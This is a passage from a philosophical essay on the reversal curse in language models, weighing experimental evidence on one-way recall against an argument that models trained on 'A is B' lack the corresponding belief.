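# The reversal curse and whether one-way recall shows that a language model lacks a belief

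## The reversal curse and the argument from it against belief

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model trained on a fact in one order ("A is B") to produce A when given B. In the standard example, from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when given her name and asked for her son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They found the same asymmetry for hundreds of other celebrities and their parents, and in models they had trained on invented facts. A reporter for The Decoder tried the question independently in *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*. GPT-4 failed again, at one point declining on privacy grounds, and linked mother and son only after both names had appeared in the same chat.

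The Cruise and Pfeiffer example is now a better illustration than test, because the 2023 paper prints the reversed sentence and later models may well have trained on it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) still found the effect in twelve of the thirteen more recent models they tested. Those twelve recalled facts less often when the question reversed the order of the source text.

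If a person said that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and a minute later had no idea who Pfeiffer's son was, we would wonder whether they had believed what they said or were only repeating a phrase. The same doubt arises about the model, and it suggests an argument that the model has no belief about the matter.

### Weights, training and the prompt

A language model is a neural network, a large web of connected simple units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training sets these weights. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The model learns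 P(token i | token 1, …, token i−1), the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. Training on this task, called next-token prediction, over trillions of words yields a model that can continue almost any text.

Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of "Mary" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", then of "Lee" after "Mary", and so on. The network never has to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", because the mother's name comes last. The reversal curse is the finding that the weight changes from this training generally do not help with that reverse prediction, though they could have.

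Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. Companies use it to turn a raw text-predictor into a chatbot. Experimenters use it because they seldom know what was in a model's original training data. They can invent a composer called Uriah Hawthorne, fine-tune the model on sentences that put the name before the description, and be confident that the model was never trained on the fact in the reverse order.

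Trained-in knowledge is information stored in a model's weights, and in-context knowledge is information in the text the model is reading when it answers. Calling this information "knowledge" is customary and doesn't imply that the model has or lacks beliefs. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared researchers' use of the word with definitions in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and found inconsistencies and gaps.

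The reversal curse affects only knowledge acquired in training. Berglund and colleagues also showed that when "A is B" appears in the prompt, models answer the reverse question almost without error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the problem comes from how training stores facts, and that models can understand that a relation runs both ways. A reader's comment on Berglund and colleagues' forum post, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, helps explain the difference. The reader wrote that people remember bits of what they have read, whereas training merely updates a model's weights. On this account, a model asked the reverse question has no remembered sentence to reverse.

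### Which reversals count

The shorthand "A is B" can mislead because "is" does not always express identity. It does in the experiments on invented people, since Berglund and colleagues wrote each description to fit exactly one person. Identity is symmetric, so if A is the same person as B, B is the same person as A. Another reader of the forum post objected that "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple", which is right about English but does not apply to these experiments.

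The Cruise and Pfeiffer example reverses a family relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a definition that covers both cases. Training presents a fact of the form ARB, meaning that A stands in relation R to B, and the model must then get from B to A by the converse relation, R⁻¹. For example, "child of" is the converse of "parent of". A forward question gives the item that came first in training and asks for the second, and a reverse question does the opposite.

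Even with the right converse, the two questions may not be equally hard. A person has one mother, but a mother may have several children, so a model asked to name a child of Cruise's mother is not wrong if it names his sister. Berglund and colleagues allowed for this by asking GPT-4 each question about a child ten times and counting one correct answer as a success.

### Attributing a belief

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, the word in this usage doesn't imply doubt or conscious reflection. People believe that they have heads, for example, though they rarely think about it. To attribute a belief to someone is to say that they take a particular proposition to be true, such as that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother. Philosophers disagree about what makes such an attribution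 true.

On the representational account, a person believes something when their mind stores a representation with that content that is available for reasoning and action. On the dispositional account, to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions, such as to assent to it when asked, to be surprised if it turns out false, and to rely on it when planning. According to interpretationism, a system has a belief when a suitable interpreter would understand it best by attributing that belief to it, whatever its inner workings.

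In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply these accounts to "language agents", which combine a language model with a written memory, and argue that almost every version of them allows such systems to have beliefs. For a language agent, the obvious candidate for a belief is a sentence in its memory file. A language model by itself has no such file, so if GPT-4 had a belief about Cruise's mother before anyone typed a question, the belief had to be somewhere in the weights or in the pattern of answers they produce. Nobody can simply read a belief from the weights, which makes the pattern of right and wrong answers important evidence about whether the model has one.

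### The argument

The case against belief has three premises.

1. No trace: a model trained on a fact in one order shows no sign of the fact in the other order.
2. One belief: believing that A is B and believing that B is A cannot come apart.
3. General availability: a state that shows itself only under one kind of prompt is not a belief.

The conclusion is that the model does not believe that A is B.

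The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Suppose that a model trained on only one order believes that A is B. By premise 2, it also believes that B is A, so reverse questions test what it believes as directly as forward questions do. By premise 1, reverse questions bring out no sign of the fact. The state behind the forward answers is therefore detectable under only one kind of prompt, and by premise 3 it is not a belief. A further state that no prompt brings out would be an even poorer candidate for a belief.

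The argument needs Premise 2, though it can look unnecessary, because it makes the reverse question a fair test. If believing that A is B and believing that B is A were different beliefs, a model could have the first and show it under every relevant prompt, while the reverse questions tested for the second, which it had never acquired.

The no-trace premise is stronger than the observation that models get reverse questions wrong. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue also gets the question wrong, but could probably pick the name out of a list. Berglund and colleagues looked for a similar trace in fine-tuned models. For a description d, they compared P(n | d), the probability that the model gave to the right name n, with the probability that it gave to a random name from the same training set. They detected no difference.

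Calderon and colleagues, however, tested facts drawn from Wikipedia and found that models had more trouble producing the answers to reverse questions than to forward ones, but no more trouble picking them out from a set of options. Many of those facts may have appeared in both orders in the training data, so the finding does not overturn the result for invented people. It does mean that premise 1 might hold for a fact learned in only one order and fail for much of what a model has learned from the internet.

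The first support for premise 2 comes from logic. Because identity is symmetric, "A is B" and "B is A" are true in exactly the same circumstances. The same holds for "Pfeiffer is a parent of Cruise" and "Cruise is a child of Pfeiffer". It is a further step to conclude that sentences describing the same state of affairs also express the same belief, and much of the philosophy of language consists of reasons to question that step.

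Premise 3 draws on all three accounts of belief, most clearly the representational one. On that account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a stored representation is a belief only if it is ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants. If a child could finish a rhyme about Columbus when a teacher started it, but could do nothing else with the date, most people would hesitate to say that the child believes anything about 1492.

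The comparison with the child's rhyme somewhat understates what the models learned. Berglund and colleagues tested forward questions in wordings that had not occurred in the fine-tuning texts, and the models often answered them, so what they had learned was not tied to a single sentence as the rhyme is. "One kind of prompt" therefore has to mean something like "any wording in which A comes first", and a critic of the argument can reply that a state that works across so many wordings is already more than rote memory.

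Sceptics about language models have made similar arguments. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, responded to the 2023 result by calling the models "pointillistic", meaning that their answers depend on the exact details of the question and on what happened to be in the training texts. Marcus was criticising the models' reasoning and did not mention belief, but his complaint is close to premise 3. Millière and Buckner report a related worry among philosophers, that a model's outputs vary too much from prompt to prompt for it to have stable, belief-like states.

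### Four verdicts

Anyone who accepts all three premises must conclude that the model has no belief. On this view, the model that names Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother has a useful habit of completing text but believes nothing about either of them.

A second verdict is that the model has one belief with one-way access. Its defenders accept premise 2 but reject premise 3, holding that the mother's name is a cue that fails to reach the belief. Calderon and colleagues favour a similar picture, though they write about facts and recall, not belief. In their terms, a failed reverse question is usually a case of "lost keys" and seldom of "empty shelves". Where their recognition results hold, a defender of this verdict need not reject premise 3, because the fact does show up in reverse under suitable conditions and premise 1 is false.

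Others will reject premise 2 and conclude that there are two beliefs, of which the model has only one. It believes that Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer but does not believe that Pfeiffer's son is Cruise. This view gets some support from *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, in which Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had learned in training to answer in both directions. The internal evidence fitted a separate entry for each direction better than a single shared record of the fact. Separate storage need not mean separate beliefs, though, just as writing the same telephone number in two address books does not record two facts.

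The last verdict is that the question whether the model believes that A is B has no definite answer. Those who take this view reject premise 3 as a sharp rule, because they think a state can meet some of the requirements for belief without clearly being or not being a belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, treats a being with some but not all of the usual dispositions as a borderline believer, and claims that representationalists cannot account for such cases. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's revision of dispositionalism fails. Interpretationists can reach the same verdict for a different reason. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationists, held that two incompatible interpretations of a person may be equally good, and that if only one includes a given belief, there may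 be no fact about whether the person has it.

All four verdicts concern particular facts, such as who Cruise's mother is or who wrote Uriah Hawthorne's music. A model might have no belief about Pfeiffer and still have many others, including beliefs about facts it encountered in both orders, to which premise 1 does not apply. The claim that language models have no beliefs at all would need a separate argument, and there is some evidence against it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models sixteen differently framed questions about 500 cases in each of three fields, one of which involved patients who might need a test for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single number for each case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. It predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well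 for weaker ones.

The prompt contained the details of each case, so these results bear more on judgements a model forms while reading than on facts stored in its weights. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether belief consists in being predictable in this way. An interpretationist would say that it does, or nearly does, and could therefore attribute to a model a belief about a patient's kidneys but not one about Tom Cruise's mother.

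## What models can and cannot do with a fact learned in one order

The main evidence for Premise 1, that training on a fact in one order leaves no sign of it in the other, is still the 2023 work of Berglund and colleagues. The models they used are long out of date, but they trained them on facts about invented people, so the order of training is known, which it seldom is for real facts.

### Invented people

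Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, paired them at random, and divided the pairs into three sets of 30. In one set the name always came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."). In another the description always came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). The third set stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order, so each one-order set had 900 short documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on all three sets, then tested each one-order fact with new wordings.

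The largest version of GPT-3 did well when the question kept the trained order. For facts trained description first, it produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. For facts trained name first, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time. The second figure is lower partly because answers had to match exactly, and a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. On reverse questions, the model scored 0.0% for facts trained name first and 0.1% for facts trained description first, no better than answering with random names.

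Premise 1 rules out even a faint trace of the fact, so the details of the probability comparison matter too. For each fact the model was trained on with the name first, the researchers took the log probability it gave the right name after the description, averaged it over ten wordings, and did the same for a random wrong name. They repeated this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. No run showed a statistically significant difference. With 30 facts per run, the test could have missed a very small effect, but in eleven of the twelve runs the right name was slightly less likely on average than the wrong one. Using a much larger set of invented facts did not help, nor did switching to Llama, a family of models from Meta.

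The effect also appeared when models were trained on instructions instead of facts. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" got over 80% of the matching held-out questions right, but models trained on instructions that put the answer before the question got under 7%.

Berglund and colleagues also caution that a language model learns to predict what people would write, so even a model that had worked out the reverse fact might not produce it when prompted. A more specific worry is that when a document opens with "Daphne Barrington", nothing comes before the name, so the model gets no practice in producing it as an answer. Perhaps the model has the reverse fact and just hasn't learned to give such names as answers.

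Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, addressed this worry with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on the same kind of invented celebrities and added training prompts that asked only for a random name from the list of 120, so the model had practice producing every name. After ordinary fine-tuning it still failed the reverse questions, and allowing it up to sixteen attempts at each question did not help. The failure is therefore not limited to models from 2020, and lack of practice with the names does not explain it.

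### Celebrities and their parents

The best-known figures on the reversal curse come from a different experiment, which produced the example of Tom Cruise's mother. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for the child, and it succeeded 33% of the time.

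The two percentages come from different sets of questions. The experiment tested the reverse question only on pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its forward score on those pairs was necessarily 100%. Selecting pairs this way creates a gap even where no asymmetry exists. For example, a model might get each of two questions about a family right half the time, purely by luck. If we keep only the families for which it got the first question right, its score on that question becomes 100%, while its score on the other stays at 50%.

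Selection alone can't explain a score as low as 33%, though. Facts that a model can recall in one direction are probably better represented in its training data than the average fact, so if both directions were equally hard, we would expect a reverse score of at least 79% on these pairs. But the experiment can't measure the asymmetry fairly, because it didn't test for the opposite case, in which GPT-4 could name a child from the parent but not the parent from the child. Such cases probably exist. The experiment started with a list of famous people and tested GPT-4 on their parents, who were mostly less famous, and text about Tom Cruise's family usually starts with Tom Cruise.

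*Distilling Directional Verification* (Seo and Lim, 2026) provides some evidence that fame affects recall more than the family relation does. Seo and Lim tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. The models did better from child to parent when the child was notable, and better from parent to child when the parent was notable.

Berglund and colleagues called their conclusions from this experiment tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. They also suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could lower its score on questions about a celebrity's mother. To check, they tested Llama models that had received no such training, and these too named parents far more often than children. The selection problem is also milder for the Llama models, since the pairs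 were chosen based on GPT-4's answers.

For premise 1, then, the celebrity experiment is an illustration, and the invented people carry the weight.

### Picking the answer from a list

All the tests so far measure free recall or the probability of a freely produced answer. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, added a recognition test. They fine-tuned six open chat models on the invented celebrities of the 2023 study, using only the two one-order sets. They then asked every question both in an open form, where the model had to produce the answer, and in a multiple-choice form, where it had to pick from four options. The wrong options came from the same set of celebrities, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

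These results are for one of the six models, Meta's LLaMA2-13B-chat. Open answers are scored by how many of the correct answer's words they contain.

| Order in training | Question gives | Model must supply | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name | description | 95.6% | 66.8% |
| Name first | description | name | 2.2% | 70.3% |
| Description first | description | name | 91.0% | 27.8% |
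| Description first | name | description | 5.7% | 25.5% |

The open answers show the reversal curse, but the multiple-choice answers for facts trained name first do not. Given a description, the model almost never produced the name, but it picked the name from the list 70.3% of the time, slightly more often than it picked the right description when given a name. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model grasps that the person and the description go together but cannot recall the name from the description. If they are right, premise 1 is false even for facts learned in only one order.

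This is harder to accept for facts trained with the description first. The model gave the right name 91.0% of the time when answering freely, but did barely better than chance when choosing from four options that included it. The same thing happened in all six models. It would be very odd for a person to name the composer without help and then fail to find the name on a short list.

One explanation, propose-and-check, fits both halves of the table without requiring any link from description to name in the first half. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about a person by starting from the names. It takes "Uriah Hawthorne", recalls whatever its training attached to that name, and compares the result with the description in the question. If training put the name first, this works because the model is recalling in the trained direction. If training put the description first, the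 name doesn't bring up the description, and the model has to guess. A person who can't remember whose birthday falls on 12 March might do something similar by going through the family and recalling each birthday in turn.

Once the model has recalled Hawthorne's description, it still has to get from "Hawthorne is the composer" to "the composer is Hawthorne". This step is also a reversal, but the fact is now in context or close to it, and models are good at reversing facts in context.

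Lin and colleagues found evidence that models work from names. They asked some of the models to recall and write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When LLaMA2-13B-chat had to match a description to one of four names, the fact it wrote had a name as its subject 94.6% of the time for facts trained name first and 89.0% of the time for facts trained description first. In one case, the training text described the composer of an underwater symphony and then named him as Uriah Hawthorne. The model instead started from another name on the list, writing that Xavier Pendleton was the composer, and chose Pendleton.

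By itself, this finding might reflect only English style. Sentences about people tend to begin with the person, so a model asked to write down a fact might begin with a name regardless of how it reached its answer. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured, inside two of the models, how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the choice of answer. In the middle and later stages of processing, the names had considerably more influence than the descriptions. Training for 20 passes through the description-first texts instead of three still left multiple-choice scores near chance. Adding worked multiple-choice examples about other invented people helped with those people but not with the rest.

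The bottom row of the table matters most for premise 1. If training on one order left a two-way record too weak for free recall but strong enough for recognition, that record should be detectable whichever order was trained. For facts trained description first, a model given a name should then pick the right description more often than the 25% expected by chance. The six models scored between 24.2% and 28.2%. Recognition therefore fails along with recall when propose-and-check has no trained direction to use.

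A low multiple-choice score does not show that a model lacks a fact. Models did no better on description-first facts when the question gave the description, even though they certainly had the information in that case. This could be a reason not to count the low scores against a two-way record, but it is not positive evidence for one. Models scored well on recognition only when working forwards from the names would have been enough.

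Seo and Lim show directly how much models can achieve by working forwards. They gave four models 512 questions about real parents, each with a list of 64 names that included the right child. They used the probabilities that the models assigned to pick the child, rather than asking the models for an answer. One method followed the direction of the question and measured how likely each candidate's name was after "[parent]'s child is". The other started from each candidate and measured how likely the parent's name was after "[child]'s parent is".

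In principle the two methods should agree. By Bayes' theorem, for a parent p and a candidate child c,

P(c | p) = P(p | c) × P(c) / P(p).

The parent is the same for every candidate, so P(p) does not affect the ranking. If we divide the left-hand side by P(c), to correct for some names being more common than others, the candidates must rank in the same order as under P(p | c). This holds for any system whose answers in both directions come from a single consistent set of probabilities over pairs of parents and children.

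The models' answers did not fit that description. Working from each candidate child to the parent picked the right child 87.9% of the time. Working from the parent to the child, as the question did, picked the right one 73.4% of the time, even after a correction for common names. When the wrong options had similar spellings to the right name, the figures fell to 71.3% and 55.9%. One question from a separate set, with 17 candidates, was about the actress Susana Dosamantes, whose daughter is the singer Paulina Rubio. From parent to child, the models' probabilities favoured Diego Luna, whose name is likelier in general than Rubio's. After a correction for this, they favoured Odiseo Bichir. From child to parent, they favoured Rubio.

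Seo and Lim's result shows that forward knowledge is enough to produce recognition this good. It does not show that models answer multiple-choice questions this way, because Seo and Lim did the proposing and checking themselves, from outside the model. Guessing among 64 names would succeed less than 2% of the time, so the 73.4% shows that the models have a good deal of knowledge about real families in the reverse direction. However, nobody can be sure that the models learned these facts in only one order.

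### Facts from Wikipedia

The same uncertainty applies to the largest study of recent models. Calderon and colleagues collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They wanted to tell whether a model answers wrongly because it never stored the fact, which they call a failure of encoding, or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it, which they call a failure of recall.

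To test encoding, they gave the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. One passage says that three former members of another band formed the Scottish band Love and Money "along with bassist", and stops there. A model that then supplies "Bobby Paterson" has encoded the fact. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two forward ("Who was the bassist...?") and two reverse ("Which band...?"). Each model answered every question eight times, and a question counted as answered if more than half of the gradable responses were right.

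By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26 to 34% of them. Order was part of the reason. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked forward questions and 74% when asked reverse questions. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50% of the facts they did not recall. The disadvantage disappears in multiple choice, where nine of the thirteen models did better on the reverse questions. In an August 2026 summary of the work, Calderon and colleagues state that the reversal curse "is a recall problem".

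Their notion of encoding does not quite support that conclusion. The cut-off passage always mentions the band before the bassist, so a fact counts as encoded when the model can reproduce it in its original order. A model that has encoded the fact but fails the reverse question can therefore go from A to B but not from B to A, which is just the reversal curse again. Calling this a stored fact that the model can't reach assumes that the forward and reverse questions test the same piece of knowledge. That assumption is close to premise 2, and those who see two separate beliefs reject it.

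The multiple-choice results are independent evidence, but models could have produced them by propose-and-check too. The reverse question about the bassist came with four bands to choose from: Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can start from each band and recall its members, which for Love and Money is the order the Wikipedia article uses. The equal scores on forward and reverse recognition are what we would expect if models had a two-way record of each fact, but also roughly what we would expect if they had only the forward record and used it to check each option.

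GPT-5's 74% on reverse questions and GPT-3's zero measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the reversal curse has nearly gone. GPT-3 was trained on facts about invented people, each given in one order only. GPT-5 was trained on a large part of the web, where one article on Love and Money names its bassist and another on the bassist may name his band. A model that learns each order separately, from separate sentences, will answer most reverse questions about well-documented facts. A gap of nine points is therefore compatible with no change in what models learn from a fact that appears in one order. The experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which controlled the order, suggests that little had changed in that model at least.

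Reverse questions about real facts also tend to contain extra clues. The question about the bassist has to mention that the other founders came from Friends Again, because otherwise it might have more than one right answer. A question about a film that opened at the Rome Film Festival names the director for the same reason. A model can then go forwards from Friends Again to what its members did next, or from the director to her films, without going backwards from the bassist or the festival.

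The newest models that Calderon and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The companies have since released stronger ones, so the gap on Wikipedia facts may be narrower today. Even if the gap had closed, we still wouldn't know whether premise 1 is true. To test that, researchers would need to teach a current model an invented fact in one order and ask for it in the other.

### Thinking before answering

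GPT-5 answered reverse questions almost as well as forward ones when Calderon and colleagues let it think by writing intermediate text before answering. Its recall of encoded facts rose by 12 points on forward questions and 19 points on reverse questions, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Most of the other large models showed similar gains.

If propose-and-check explains recognition, it might explain this too, though here the model has to come up with the candidates itself. Calderon and colleagues do not consider this possibility. They discuss three ways in which thinking might help. It might merely make answers more varied, so that one is more often right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find a stored fact that it would otherwise miss. They favour this last explanation.

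Their evidence against the first explanation is good, because thinking made correct answers more consistent across attempts in models trained to think, and added variety alone would not do that. Their main evidence for the explanation they favour is that thinking let models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and a much smaller share of the facts they had not encoded. But propose-and-check predicts the same difference, since checking a candidate means recalling the fact in its original order, which a model can do only if it has encoded the fact in their sense. Propose-and-check is also compatible with the greater consistency, because a model that reliably rejects wrong candidates will tend to reach the same answer each time. The results therefore don't show whether thinking lets a model recall A from B, or whether the model proposes candidates for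 A and checks them by recalling the fact from A to B.

Chaudhry and colleagues observed a model working around one-way recall. After teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash about the invented celebrities, they trained it to reason about reverse questions. They first gave it a few worked examples, written by another language model that they had instructed to recall facts, propose answers and verify them. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. For the final test, they held back 30 people whose names the model had never had to produce from a description.

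For one question, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. In the text it wrote before answering, it recalled Cassidy Hammond, the architect of a floating city, and rejected that name because the description didn't match. It then recalled and rejected a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer, the first person on Mars and more than ten others, including Uriah Hawthorne. At every step it went from a name to a description, the order in which it had learned the fact. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that thinking had not given the model direct access to the reversed fact.

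With this method, the trained model scored well above chance, where the model without thinking had failed completely, but its success rate on a single attempt stayed low and far below its performance with all the facts in the prompt. It had to generate the right name before it could check it, and its checking was unreliable. In a companion experiment with made-up categories, thinking helped much more when other learned facts offered an indirect way to the answer than when the model had only the bare reversal. This may be why thinking helps GPT-5 so much on Wikipedia facts, where the questions contain many clues that narrow down the answer.

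Chaudhry and colleagues trained the model to propose and check, so their experiment shows that this can work but doesn't show that other models do it unprompted. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint that they do. It examines why thinking helps with simple factual questions at all. Gekhman and colleagues read what the models wrote and found that it seldom contained step-by-step reasoning. More often the models listed possible answers, recalled related facts or described how they would search. The study did not focus on reverse questions, and its experiments point to at least two other sources of improvement.

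One source of the benefit from thinking is extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of difficult questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The repeated text contained no candidate names, so the model wasn't visibly proposing or checking answers. The other source is the recall of related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it answered at once and the right one after listing the kings in order. It still found the answer when the researchers gave it the list without the statement about the tenth king. This looks more like reciting a series from the beginning to reach the missing item than like checking candidates.

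Gekhman and colleagues connect their results with a 2025 study, which several of them worked on, showing that a model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it in a very large number of attempts. Such hidden knowledge is a general reason for caution about premise 1, because sixteen failed attempts, or even a thousand, do not prove that the model hasn't encoded the fact. But the study is not evidence that training on one order leaves hidden knowledge of the reverse fact. For invented people, the closest thing to a test of that is still the comparison of probabilities, which found no trace of such knowledge.

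How far premise 1 holds depends on what counts as a sign of the fact. If the sign has to be a direct link from B to A, the evidence from controlled training supports the premise. Free answers, probabilities and repeated attempts don't reveal such a link, and models recognize the correct answer only where they could do so without one. But the argument against belief requires that reverse questions bring out no sign of the fact at all, and models do answer some of these questions by using what they learned in the forward order.

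A defender of the argument can dismiss the multiple-choice results because the options put A back into the prompt, which turns a reverse question into several forward ones. That objection does not apply to the free-diver question, where the prompt contained only the description and the model supplied the names. The defender would have to say that only an immediate answer counts, and that a model shows no sign of having a fact if it must write other text before reaching it. We do not usually hold people to that standard. Someone who remembers whose birthday it is by going through the family has shown that they know, even if it took them a minute.

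## Whether "A is B" and "B is A" are one belief or two

Premise 2 is that one cannot believe that A is B without believing that B is A, or believe that B is A without believing that A is B. A reverse question is a fair test of the belief behind the forward answer only if this premise is true. To judge it, we need to separate four changes that are all called reversal.

- Swapping the sides of an identity turns "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" into "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
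- Taking the converse relation turns "Pfeiffer is a parent of Cruise" into "Cruise is a child of Pfeiffer".
- Asking for the other member of the pair turns "Who is Cruise's mother?" into "Whose mother is Pfeiffer?"
- Exchanging the roles turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John".

Reversing an identity ("A is B" to "B is A") or restating a relation from the other side ("A is B's parent" to "B is A's child") gives a sentence that is true in exactly the same circumstances. Asking for A given B instead of B given A changes only which part of the fact the speaker supplies. Exchanging the roles ("A admires B" to "B admires A") makes a new claim, which may be false even if the original is true.

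The reversal curse can look like new support for a famous argument about neural networks, which centres on swapping the roles in a thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. A tourist who memorises a phrase book lacks it, because any one phrase can be learned without the rest. They concluded that thoughts, like sentences, must be built from reusable parts, and that the mind is therefore not a connectionist network, the kind of system that includes today's language models.

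But systematicity is about which thoughts a thinker can have at all, whereas the reversal curse is about which facts a model can produce. Someone who believes that John loves the girl has no reason to conclude that she loves him. Models with the reversal curse can also handle sentences in both orders. The GPT-3 models that failed on Daphne Barrington had learned other facts with the description first, and models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

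### When a reversal is valid

A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log argued that the failure Berglund and colleagues found was proper caution, because "is" often marks membership of a group, as in "Socrates is a man". A model that has read millions of such sentences might be right not to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

Other readers replied that the definite article in "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" rules this reading out. Definite descriptions of real people can still be ambiguous. The abstract quoted on the blog used Olaf Scholz, "the ninth Chancellor of Germany", as its example, but a reader noted that the ninth chancellor is Friedrich Ebert if the count starts in 1871.

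Even group membership has a valid reverse, though. If Socrates is a man, then one of the men is Socrates, and someone who has just learned this should be slightly more likely to say "Socrates" when asked to name a man. A reverse question with many right answers is harder to score, but the original sentence still helps answer it. Caution also doesn't explain why models so readily reverse the same sentences when they appear in a prompt.

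Several experiments avoid the problem. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same invented people and formally required names and descriptions to match one to one. They fine-tuned two Llama models on the name-first facts. The models completed 67% and 59% of the forward prompts correctly, and none of the reverse ones.

Marriage also gives a valid converse, at least where people have one spouse at a time. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of inferring "Bob's wife is Alice" from "Alice's husband is Bob". After training in one direction, the paper's billion-weight model almost always failed reversal tasks, but a change to the training data raised its success rate to 50%.

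Facts about parents and children need more careful testing, since a question may have more than one right answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* reports an experiment that trained models to name the child when given the parent, then asked them to name either parent when given the child. Qwen-3.5, with 4 billion weights, scored 99% in the trained direction and 3% in reverse. The reversal curse therefore occurs even when the reversal is clearly valid.

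### How finely to divide what people believe

Even if "B is A" follows logically from "A is B", the two sentences might express different beliefs. Philosophers call what a person believes the content of the belief, and they disagree about when two sentences have the same content.

The coarsest account in wide use is associated with Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this account, the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it is true. For the belief that Pfeiffer is a parent of Cruise, the content is

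{w : Pfeiffer is a parent of Cruise in w},

where w ranges over possible situations. Cruise is a child of Pfeiffer in every one of these situations and in no others, so the converse sentence has the same content. The same goes for the two sentences about Hawthorne. Anyone who believes one member of such a pair thereby believes the other, which is just what premise 2 requires.

However, this account also merges beliefs that seem obviously different. "2 + 2 = 4" is true in every possible situation, and so is Fermat's Last Theorem, so on this account anyone who believes the first also believes the second. A common reply is that people who doubt the theorem don't realise that its words express something they already believe. This reply is less convincing for the reversal curse, because models do seem to recognise that the two sentences are equivalent when one of them is in the prompt. A better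 defence of the coarse account is that the model has the belief but the reverse question fails to bring it out.

Gottlob Frege divided contents more finely, by including the way a person thinks of an object. One of the Language Log readers gave a standard example. Tom may believe that Tully denounced Catiline without believing that Cicero did, because he doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same Roman. On Frege's view these are two beliefs, since thinking of someone as Cicero is different from thinking of him as Tully.

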